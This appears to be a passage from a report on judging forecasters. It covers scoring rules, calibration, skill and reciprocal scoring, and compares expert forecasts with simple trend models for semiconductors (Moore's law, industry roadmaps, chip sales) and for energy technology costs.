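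Scoring each percentile by its squared distance from the outcome is improper, because a forecaster could lower her expected penalty by setting every percentile equal to her average expectation, which would hide her uncertainty.

### When an unlikely event happens

Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 9%, and it happens.

| | Stated 2% | Stated 9% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
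| Brier score if it happens | 0.960 | 0.828 | 0.132 |
| Log score if it happens | 3.91 | 2.41 | 1.50 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | 0.0077 |
| Log score if it doesn't | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.074 |

Both forecasts did terribly on the Brier score, and their scores are close. The Brier gap of 0.132 and the log gap of 1.50 are in different units, so it helps to compare each with a more ordinary difference of opinion. If one person gives an event 60%, another gives it 75%, and it happens, their scores differ by 0.098 on the Brier score and 0.22 on the log score. The gap between the 2% and 9% forecasts is therefore about 1.4 times as large as this one on the Brier score, but nearly seven times as large on the log score.

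The contrast grows as probabilities shrink. If the forecasters had said 0.1% and 1%, their Brier scores would have been 0.998 and 0.980, a difference that would be negligible in any long record. Their log scores would have differed by 2.3. The log difference depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is the same for 1% and 10% as for 0.001% and 0.01%.

Decisions about rare events with serious consequences usually depend on ratios between probabilities. If a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 5%. Someone who trusts the 2% forecast won't buy it and someone who trusts the 9% forecast will, while someone who trusts either the 60% or the 75% forecast will buy it. The log score is therefore better for such events.

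The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a careless answer or a typing error can ruin an otherwise excellent record. Organisers can prevent this by setting a minimum probability, such as 0.1%, before the forecasts come in. The minimum has to be low enough to preserve the differences they want to measure.

The log score is harsher on the person who said 2%, but it also gives her more credit each time a similar event doesn't happen. She would make up for her one bad result after 21 such non-events on the log score and after 18 on the Brier score. Over a long record, the two scores can still favour different people. If events of this kind happen 5% of the time, the Brier score favours the 2% forecaster, who is off by three percentage points rather than four. The log score favours the 9% forecaster, because it penalises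 understating a small chance more than overstating it by a similar amount. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a grader has to choose the rule that fits the purpose.

If one forecaster gave an event a 9% chance and another gave it 2%, and the event happens, that is evidence for the first forecaster but doesn't settle who was right. The event was 4.5 times as likely if the first forecaster was right as if the second was.

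### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. Someone who knows only this rate and says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster gives 40 of the events a 60% chance, and 24 of them happen. She gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.15. The improvement comes from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

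Suppose a third person sorts the events into the same two groups but says 80% where she said 60%. His discrimination is the same as hers, but he is overconfident, and his score is 0.166. The average Brier score splits into three parts, which in his case are 0.21 for the difficulty of the questions, minus 0.06 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for poor calibration. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Anyone who notices that his 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time can lower them to 60%, but a similar adjustment wouldn't help the person who says 30% every time, because he has no information about which events are more likely.

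In *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) describe a similar split for proper scores in general. They call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to the resolution of a question. For distribution forecasts, they recommend the narrowest spread that is still calibrated. For example, a forecaster's 80% ranges for battery prices should contain the actual price about 80% of the time, and among forecasters who achieve that, the one with the narrowest ranges is the most useful.

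### Skill and difficulty

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on forecasting records, argues that a Brier or log score is mostly meaningless without something sensible to compare it with. A skill score provides this comparison and is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a baseline's. The better-informed forecaster above scored 0.15, which gives her a skill of 40% against the rule "always say 50%", whose Brier score is always 0.25. Against the rule "always say 30%", her skill is only 29%. Her forecasts are the same in both cases, so a skill score means little unless we know the baseline.

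Always forecasting 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. Mantic, an AI forecasting company, describes Metaculus' baseline score as 100 times the base-2 logarithm of the forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the probability from pure chance, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen earns about 97 points out of 100, so anyone could collect points by answering questions about events that almost everybody considers unlikely. The past rate of similar events would be a harder baseline to beat.

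Comparing people who answered the same questions accounts for unequal difficulty more directly. Metaculus' peer score is a forecaster's baseline score minus the average for everyone on that question. If the only two forecasters gave 2% and 9% to an event that happened, their baseline scores would be about −464 and −247, and their peer scores −108 and +108. Good Judgment Open likewise ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Researchers can also divide scores by their spread on each question, so that a question with large numbers, such as a count of vaccinations, doesn't outweigh a question about temperature.

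These adjustments have drawbacks. A peer score depends on who else took part, so the same forecast scores higher against weak forecasters than against strong ones. Subtracting other people's scores keeps a rule proper, because a forecaster can't change those scores by altering her own answer. Dividing by a baseline's score is riskier, since that score can depend on the outcome, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous warn that skill scores aren't necessarily proper.

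Prizes can also undermine a proper scoring rule, because honest forecasts give an entrant the best expected score but not the best chance of coming first. If a hundred entrants compete for one prize and all believe that each of ten events has an even chance, an entrant who honestly says 50% every time will almost certainly lose to someone who gave more extreme probabilities and got lucky. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests keeping winners anonymous if prestige matters more to them than money. It also suggests paying a group according to its joint Brier score, which gives members a reason to share what they know.

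### How many questions it takes

Luck makes short records unreliable. To see by how much, suppose that one forecaster always states the true chance q and another always misses it by an amount e. The expected difference between their Brier scores is e² per question. Chance makes the actual difference vary around that figure, with a standard deviation of 2e√(q(1 − q)). For the expected average difference to be two standard errors away from zero, the usual rough test for ruling out luck, the number of questions has to be about

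n = 16q(1 − q) / e².

If the true chance is always 50% and the weaker forecaster is always ten percentage points off, this comes to 400 questions. An error of 20 points takes only 100 questions to detect, and an error of five points takes 1,600. With the ten-point error, the better forecaster would pass the test only about half the time on 400 questions, and would need nearly 800 to have an 80% chance of passing.

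The choice of score also affects how many questions it takes to tell forecasters apart. If events happen 9% of the time, distinguishing a forecaster who always says 9% from one who always says 2% takes about 270 questions with the Brier score and about 180 with the log score.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but technology questions often aren't. A lithium shortage could raise the price of battery packs, delay new factories and reduce sales of electric cars, and a forecaster who foresaw it would score well on all three questions. If the score differences on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as nine independent questions.

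Picking the best performer from a crowd requires even more evidence. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament designers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, some of whom will reach the top by luck. The best safeguard is to test the top performers on new questions, and the superforecasters stayed accurate when tested this way in later years.

### When the answer comes too late

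At ten resolved questions a year, a forecaster would need 40 years to build a record of 400, and people who forecast events in 2080 may die before their questions resolve. Forecasts of catastrophes are also hard to reward, because the catastrophe itself may prevent payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. It gives the example of a firm that will pay a forecaster at the end of the quarter for estimating its risk of bankruptcy. She has an incentive to say zero, because she won't be paid if the firm goes bankrupt.

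Reciprocal scoring means scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into independent groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

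The argument depends heavily on what the forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. A forecaster who makes no effort would answer zero, one who does a quick search would answer 100 million, and one who models the question carefully would answer 500 million. If all three answer zero, that answer is stable, because none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true of 500 million. If they know that one of them always does the careful work, only 500 million is stable. But this solution assumes that careful forecasters expect each other to reach the same answer, and experts who disagree about technology have no reason to expect that.

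In the main experiment, 1,284 people from Prolific, an online survey panel, answered ten questions in June 2021 about COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and other quantities that would be known by the end of the month. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups, which were told that their accuracy would be measured by Brier scores, by closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or not at all. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the group that expected no scoring. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and both were clearly more accurate than the third.

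A second measure used all five percentiles that people gave for each question, and the reciprocal group did worse on it than the Brier group (p = 0.03). That result is hard to interpret because the researchers scored each percentile by its squared distance from the outcome, an improper rule that rewards hiding uncertainty. The reciprocal group could have scored worse just by giving wider ranges. The incentives weren't strictly proper either, because in both scored groups only the top five people won the $100 bonuses.

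Lehmann's more basic doubt about the design is that participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they could reasonably assume were better informed, rather than those of a group like their own. He considers this closer to proxy scoring, which grades forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome, such as the crowd's average (*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, 2017). The experiment therefore shows that amateurs try harder when they expect to be compared with a respected panel. It doesn't show that two groups of rival experts would give honest answers about 2080, especially since all ten questions resolved within four weeks.

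Other evidence is mixed. Lehmann reports that in a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, proxy scoring improved forecasts of low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did. But in an earlier experiment on a related method, players were paid for matching one another's reports and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Players who received a flat fee told the truth more often. Collusion was easy because the game was simple and had many rounds. It would be much harder in a one-off survey with anonymous groups.

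The most important objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards conformity. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished test results and believes a new battery has a 30% chance of reaching the market by 2050, but expects the other group's median to be 8%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, her best answer is 8%, and the organiser never learns what she knows. Karger and colleagues respond that large teams make such secrets rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This response works for an obscure article that anyone might find, but not for a company's unpublished test results.

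Their mathematical model also leaves out much of the pressure to conform. Each forecaster in the model sees only her own independent evidence and has no prior expectation about the answer, so her estimate of the truth is also her best guess of what others will say. Real forecasters have often read the same well-known report. Someone who thinks the report is wrong should still expect the others to lean towards it, so the reward gives her a reason to move her own forecast towards it too.

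Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions with no checkable answer. Two teams of skilled forecasters independently estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a generally enthusiastic commentary, cautions that even if forecasts match the best published research, the forecasters may only have found the same paper. The exercise also included two totals that could later be compared with official counts. The median forecast of American deaths without the extra policies was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The reported figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes submitted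 forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by an average of 15%.

Astral Codex Ten also discusses a reader's idea for forecasting distant events with a chain of prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. Today's market would pay out based on the price of a similar market in five years, that market based on the price of the next, and so on until the last market pays out on the actual result. Each bet would settle within five years, and someone with private knowledge could profit if it became public by then. But bets on a mistaken belief that lasted for decades would still pay well in every market except the last.

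Reciprocal scoring is least suitable for measuring how far experts disagree, because it rewards them for moving closer together. A survey can avoid this by asking each person for her own forecast and, separately, for her prediction of the group's answers. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, calculates rewards from both answers. Lehmann found little evidence that the formula makes people more honest, since most experiments simply told participants that the truth would earn the highest reward. Asking both questions is still useful without the formula. The engineer could report her own 30% and her guess of 8% for everyone else, and the organiser would know to ask her why they differ.

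## Testing experts against simple trends: semiconductors

Computer chips have one of the longest and steadiest records of improvement of any technology, and chipmakers have published forecasts for decades. The industry is therefore a good place to test whether experts' forecasts are more accurate than simply assuming the trend will continue.

### A trend with error bars

A trend line alone is a poor baseline, because it doesn't show how large a miss we should expect. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the spread that belongs around it. They use the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, since a cost that falls by a steady percentage becomes a straight line on a log scale. If y is the log cost, then each year

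yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is random noise with standard deviation K. This model is a random walk with drift. The forecast log cost τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τμ.

The random walk model treats shocks differently from a line fitted through past prices. Suppose a price has been falling by 10% a year and should now be $100, but a shortage has pushed it up to $120. The fitted line predicts about $90 for next year, as if the shortage had never happened. The random walk starts from $120 and predicts $108. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

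To estimate the drift, a forecaster subtracts the first log cost from the latest one and divides by m, the number of yearly changes in the record. The years in between cancel out, so a record that happens to start during a shortage will make progress look too fast. If the noise in one year is independent of the noise in the next, the expected squared error of the forecast, measured in units of K², is

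(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from noise, which builds up year after year. The τ²/m comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is also an estimate. The typical error ten years ahead is 3.7 times one year's noise when the estimates use 36 yearly changes, and 7.7 times when they use only five.

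Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They went through each cost record year by year, used only the previous six years of data, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The reason is that a good year tends to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. Allowing for this takes one more number, θ, which measures how far a shock carries over into the next year. A value of 0.63 fitted the errors well, and the variance of the forecast in log cost becomes K²A/(1 + θ²), where

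A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

The table applies this to two of their chip records, for a product that initially costs $100. The records end before 2015, so the table is a worked example, not a current forecast.

| | Memory chips (DRAM) | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Drift μ | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Yearly noise K | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Yearly changes m | 36 | 37 |
| Median cost after ten years | $1.11 | $0.67 |
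| 80% range | $0.11 to $11.50 | $0.15 to $2.90 |

For memory, the median is 100 × e^(−4.5), or $1.11. A is 32.2, so the standard deviation of the log cost is 0.38 × √(32.2/1.40), or about 1.83. The 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, from about a tenth of the median to ten times the median. An expert who predicted $5 when the cost turned out to be $1 would therefore have made an ordinary error. The forecast is still informative, because it gives less than a 1% chance that memory will cost as much after ten years as it did at the start.

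The hindcasts probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through those records wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Still, the method takes little effort and its errors are known, which isn't true of most expert forecasts. In an earlier comparison, experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production instead of time, did about equally well.

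### Moore's law as a forecast

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published his forecast in *Electronics* magazine in April 1965. The number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade, from about 60 components to 65,000 by 1975. The densest memory chips of 1976 stored 16,384 bits, using one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so they had about 33,000 components plus some supporting circuitry. Moore had predicted a thousandfold increase, and a year after his target date the actual number was about half what he forecast. He had only about six years of data, so his accuracy was probably due to luck as well as insight.

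In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This is what most people now mean by Moore's law, and it was even more accurate. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, which is a doubling every 2.1 years. Kahn and Wiener's computing predictions, about 80% of which came true, depended on the same trend.

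People often quote a doubling time of 18 months instead of two years. Over 22 years, doubling every two years gives an increase of about 2,000-fold, while doubling every 18 months gives 26,000-fold. The actual increase from the 8086 to the Pentium 4 was about 1,450-fold, so whether Moore's law was right depends on which doubling time one uses.

The date of the slowdown depends on the company and the measure. In 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that new generations of the company's chips were arriving closer to every two and a half years than every two. The next generation took even longer. By this measure, Moore's 1975 forecast held for about four decades, much longer than he had claimed it would.

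Many people announced the end of Moore's law too early. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how the US chip industry planned its research in the 1990s. In 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years. But the planners couldn't agree on when or how it would slow down, so they assumed it would continue. That was a good decision for transistor counts, though it didn't come from a successful forecast.

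It is hard to say how many such warnings were wrong, because "Moore's law will end within ten years" might refer to the number of transistors, their cost or their speed, and progress on these slowed at different times. It was also reasonable to worry. If a trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year, the best guess for any single year is that it will continue, but the chance that it lasts 15 years is only 46%.

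### What the roadmaps got right and wrong

The US Semiconductor Industry Association published its first 15-year roadmap after Moore chaired a workshop of about 200 specialists in November 1992. The roadmap set targets for chips at three-year intervals up to 2007. Engineers from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, whose last edition came out in 2016. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, give the original targets, so we can compare those for 2007 with what the industry later sold.

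| | 1992 target for 2007 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest features | 0.10 micrometres | "90-nanometre" (0.09-micrometre) chips by early 2004 |
| Memory chip (DRAM) | 16 gigabits | About 1 gigabit in 2007, and 16 gigabits around 2018 |
| Area of a processor chip | 1,250 mm² | Lithography machines could expose only about 860 mm² at once |
| Wafer diameter | 200–400 mm | 300 mm |

The 1992 roadmap's feature-size target was too cautious by about three years. It projected 0.12 micrometres for 2004, but manufacturers were selling 0.13-micrometre chips in 2001. An earlier and more ambitious plan, MicroTech 2000, had aimed for 0.12 micrometres by 2000, which was too early by about a year. These comparisons are approximate because names such as "90-nanometre" had stopped matching any single dimension on the chip.

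The memory target was far too high. It assumed that capacity would double every 18 months. Moore's two-year doubling, applied to the 16-megabit chip of 1992, gives about 3 gigabits for 2007, much closer to the 1 gigabit that manufacturers were selling. But a forecaster in 1992 would have had little reason to choose the slower rate. Chip capacity had risen from about 1,000 bits in 1970 to 16 million in 1992, and extending that trend gives about 12 gigabits for 2007, nearly as far off as the roadmap's target. The roadmap missed partly because it expected memory chips to grow from 132 to 1,000 mm², while makers kept them small because small chips are cheaper.

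Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, was the worst failure. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap projected nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and mainstream desktop processors in 2016 ran at a little over 4. The power a chip uses for switching rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. As long as each new generation ran on a lower voltage, engineers could raise the speed without overheating the chip. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. Even the no-change rule would have easily beaten the roadmap. Applied in 2004, it would have missed the 2016 speed by only about 10%.

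The same specialists, using much the same method, were too pessimistic about one quantity and much too optimistic about two others. A reader in 2001 couldn't have told from the roadmap which trend was about to break. Probability ranges might at least have shown which targets the roadmap's writers trusted less.

### Did the roadmap fulfil itself?

A common explanation for Moore's law is that the roadmap made it come true. If equipment suppliers expect every chipmaker to need a new generation of machines in three years, they will have it ready, and each chipmaker will buy it for fear of falling behind. Suppliers and chipmakers did plan this way. Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the 1992 roadmap to plan development and decide on investments. The roadmap also led SEMATECH's board to begin new work on chip design, testing and packaging.

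The missed targets are evidence against the strong form of this claim. The clock-speed projection was also public, but planning for 29 gigahertz didn't stop transistors from leaking current. Wafer diameter is a better test because it depends heavily on suppliers agreeing on a size. The 1992 roadmap listed wafers of up to 400 mm, but the industry settled on 300 mm. Later editions scheduled 450 mm wafers for about 2012, but nobody put them into production, largely because the new equipment would have cost too much.

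Feature sizes also shrank faster than planned. If the roadmap had been self-fulfilling, they should have shrunk on schedule, although companies racing to beat it could have made them shrink sooner. Costs had been falling for decades before anyone drew up a roadmap, and they also fell for the plastics and chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data.

The roadmap may still have had a smaller effect. Its 1992 targets for feature size and complexity followed historical trends, so meeting them would not show whether the roadmap or the existing trend was responsible. The roadmap probably helped companies coordinate on progress that was already possible, and may have made some of it happen sooner. This is a reason to give its writers less credit for a target they met than an outsider would deserve for the same prediction.

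### Forecasting next quarter's sales

Forecasts of chip sales allow a more direct comparison between experts and statistical models. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies, collects the industry's monthly sales figures. Its members meet every May and November to agree on a forecast, and an algorithm updates it with new data every February and August. The members know about customer orders, contracts and new products that outsiders don't.

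Steinmeister and Pauly (2025), in *Human vs. Machines*, compared these forecasts with those of eight statistical and machine-learning models, and with the median of the eight, across 110 product categories from January 2018 to August 2023. The models used only each category's own past sales. They included exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones, and more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

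The experts were more accurate than the models when the models had data only up to the end of the previous quarter. The best model's average squared and absolute errors were 33% and 17% higher than the experts'. WSTS's algorithm did much worse than its experts, and the best model's squared error was 66% lower than the algorithm's.

The experts had an advantage, however, because they meet about halfway through the quarter they are forecasting, when the first month is already over. Steinmeister and Pauly therefore gave the models the first month's sales too, and the result reversed. The best model's squared error was 36% lower than the experts', and its absolute error was 28% lower. The share of product categories in which the experts' forecasts were the most accurate fell from nearly half to between 7% and 13%, depending on the measure of error.

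Some of this reversal is automatic, because knowing one of the three months leaves only two to forecast, which should cut the squared error by about a third. That alone would take the best model from 33% worse than the experts to about 11% better. The remaining improvement suggests that the latest month is also a good guide to the next two.

The second contest was less clearly fair. Each company at the meeting knows its own sales for the first month, but WSTS publishes the industry's total only when it releases the forecast. The models therefore used a total that the experts perhaps hadn't calculated. But WSTS could easily take that total into account before publishing, so a customer who wants the best forecast has good reason to prefer the models, or a combination of the models and the experts' forecast.

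The comparison covers only 11 expert meetings. Its 110 categories are not independent tests, because many are parts of larger ones and a slump affects most of them at once. Infineon, a German chipmaker, supported the research through a collaboration with the university in Dortmund where both authors work. Simple models such as exponential smoothing generally did better than more complex ones. Experts gained no advantage in categories with short histories, where people usually expect judgement to help most.

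### When the market doubled

Accuracy over the next three months is weak evidence of accuracy over the next year or two. Artificial intelligence has since transformed the chip market, and the annual forecasts made just before that change are a harder test.

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), an analyst's review of old forecasts, includes a January 2024 model that was close for its first year and about 10% too low for its second. The best-known forecasters had at least nine more months of data and did no better. The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted 2025 sales of $717 billion, and WSTS predicted $697 billion (TechPowerUp, 2024). Gartner and WSTS count sales slightly differently, so the table compares each forecast with the same organisation's later figure, taken from Gartner (2026) and, for WSTS, from *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de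 ventes en 2027* (Libnanews, 2026).

| Forecast | Year | Predicted sales | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of January 2024 | 2024 | $645bn | $630.5bn | +2% |
| Model of January 2024 | 2025 | $718bn | $795.6bn | −10% |
| Gartner, October 2024 | 2025 | $717bn | $809.0bn | −11% |
| WSTS, December 2024 | 2025 | $697bn | $795.6bn | −12% |
| WSTS, December 2025 | 2026 | $975bn | $1,803bn (forecast) | −46% |

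The $1,803 billion in the last row is an estimate that WSTS made in December 2026, before the year was over. But WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) put sales for the first six months at $702 billion, so the $975 billion forecast that DQI reported in 2025 was far too low whatever the final figure is. Under a 2022 forecast, the market would reach $1 trillion in 2030, but it has almost certainly passed that mark four years early.

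A crude rule that sales will grow at the same rate as the year before would have predicted 2025 sales better than the official forecast did. In December 2024, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Poised for Strong Growth in 2024 and 2025* (2024) estimated 2024 sales at $627 billion, up 19%. Another 19% rise would give $746 billion for 2025, which is 6% too low, or half the error of the official forecast. But because sales fell in 2023, the same rule would have predicted another fall for 2024, when they rose by about a fifth. It also does no better for 2026, because growth of around 22% in 2025 implies a market of only about $950 billion.

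Most of the surprise came from memory chips. According to Libnanews, WSTS expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, an increase that accounts for 79% of the whole market's growth. Demand from AI data centres has increased the amount of memory sold, and the shortage has raised prices. Bajarin says early forecasters treated the recovery in memory as an ordinary cycle that would level off once prices returned to normal.

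The forecasters assumed, as a fitted trend line does, that a high price would fall back towards its old path, while a random walk takes today's price as the new starting point. The random walk would have been more accurate for 2026, but it would be badly wrong if new factories brought prices down again. The forecasters were also predicting revenue, which can double because a product is scarce, without any improvement in the product, so someone who forecast memory chip technology perfectly could still have underestimated the market by half.

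### Which transistor comes next

A trend doesn't show which technology will continue it. In 1987, SEMATECH's planners set a target that the industry could reach, features of 0.35 micrometres, but they didn't foresee how it would get there. One option on their list was to print the patterns with X-rays. The industry reached that size by improving the ultraviolet method it already used, a choice it didn't settle on until 1994.

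Morgan (2023), in *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment*, asked specialists a similar question about what might replace today's silicon (CMOS) transistors. The study used expert elicitation, a structured way of interviewing specialists for their judgements, often as probabilities. By June 2023, Morgan's team had interviewed seven people individually and hoped to reach ten. They called the results preliminary.

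The interviewers first asked whether the experts agreed with published reviews that no completely new technology was likely to replace CMOS as the basic building block of computing within ten years. The experts broadly agreed, though some thought a replacement was plausible after that. Their forecast is probably right, but it is weak evidence of skill because the no-change rule gives the same forecast. Starting with the published view may also have biased their answers towards it. The written summary gives no probabilities, so even in 2033 nobody will be able to tell how confident each expert was.

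Each expert then chose two or three technologies they knew well from a list of twelve and judged how far each had developed. For three of the technologies, including carbon nanotube transistors, they thought a demonstration alongside an older generation of CMOS would cost around $100 million. They thought proving that the devices could be sold commercially would cost about $1 billion, mainly because researchers would need access to full-size production equipment to find out how much the devices vary and how many work.

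Tunnel transistors show why that second step matters. In an ordinary transistor, electrons must get over an energy barrier. In a tunnel transistor, they pass through it by a quantum effect, which can take less voltage. Simulations suggested that these devices would switch faster and use less energy than the best CMOS, and researchers in earlier programmes considered them a leading candidate to replace it. The experts told Morgan that progress had since stalled. The effect depends on very precise control of the material, which is expensive, and small variations had eliminated most of the expected gains.

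The simulations modelled a device with ideal materials, but a chipmaker has to produce billions of nearly identical devices at a price customers will pay. An expert in the physics of tunnelling could therefore be right about how the device works but wrong about whether anyone will use it. The experts had also chosen which technologies to assess, and people who know a device well often work on it. For both reasons, they may share a bias towards optimism about the remaining candidates.

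## Testing experts against simple trends: energy

Energy is a fuller test of expert judgement than the chip roadmaps because researchers have asked energy experts for ranges of future costs, not just single targets, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. The usual statistical alternative to expert forecasts is the experience curve, which predicts a technology's cost from how much of it the world has already made.

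### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time total output doubled. If C is the unit cost and X is cumulative production, the rule is

C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^ω.

Here C₀ and X₀ are the starting values, and ω is negative for a product that gets cheaper. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that ω is −0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^−0.38 is 0.77, each doubling cuts the cost by 23%. A panel that costs $100 when the world has made 1,000 gigawatts (GW) of them should cost $77 at 2,000 GW, $59 at 4,000 GW and $45 at 8,000 GW. The paper's estimates imply a cut of 38% per doubling for memory chips and only 5% for wind turbines.

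To predict the cost in a given year from an experience curve, a forecaster also has to predict production. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r on a log scale, the log cost changes by ωr every year, so the experience curve becomes an ordinary time trend. For solar panels r was 0.318, or about 37% a year, which makes ωr −0.1208. The directly measured yearly change in log cost was −0.121. The two methods therefore gave almost the same forecasts and made similar errors.

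Cumulative production grows more steadily than yearly production, which limits any advantage the experience curve has in boom and slump years. For black-and-white televisions, the standard deviation of yearly growth on the log scale was 0.37 for production and 0.09 for cumulative production.

Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts on 51 products, nearly all of those that Farmer and Lafond had used to test the random walk. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the time trend, even though the researchers gave it the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had tested six such methods on 62 technologies and also ranked the experience curve first.

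The two methods' forecasts differ more if growth in cumulative production changes. If that growth continued at its past rate, both methods would predict that a $100 solar panel would cost about $30 after ten years. If it halved, the experience curve would predict $55, while the time trend would still predict $30. A government deciding whether to subsidise panels needs to know which is right, and that depends on whether production causes costs to fall. Manufacturers learn from practice, but lower prices also increase production by raising sales, and research can lower costs however many panels are made. Lafond and colleagues say the correlation between production and cost is well established but the causal link is not.

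### Experts and models in 2019

The most direct comparison is Meng and colleagues (2021), *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, which checked expert and model-based forecasts against observed 2019 costs for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The alkaline type is older, and the proton exchange membrane (PEM) type needs scarce metals such as platinum and iridium.

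Meng and colleagues' database of expert forecasts includes 25 sets of elicitations from 2007 to 2016. They compared the expert forecasts with those of four models that predicted costs from either time or cumulative capacity, starting the models at various past dates and running them forward to 2019, over at most ten years.

Each method gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six, the experts' and the models' medians were both higher than the actual cost, so both had expected too little progress.

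The experts' ranges were therefore too narrow, and most were also centred too high. The narrowness seems to persist. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030 across ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

A model can score many hits by giving very wide ranges, so its more accurate medians are better evidence of skill. That evidence is still weak, because if two methods were equally good, one of them would come closer on at least five of six independent technologies about 22% of the time. These six weren't independent, since the same climate policies helped wind and solar, and the two electrolysers are closely related. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary that quotes the researchers, adds that some expert ranges contained the outcome and that the result doesn't show models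 to be better in most cases. The experts also made their forecasts in advance, whereas the researchers ran the models after they knew the 2019 costs.

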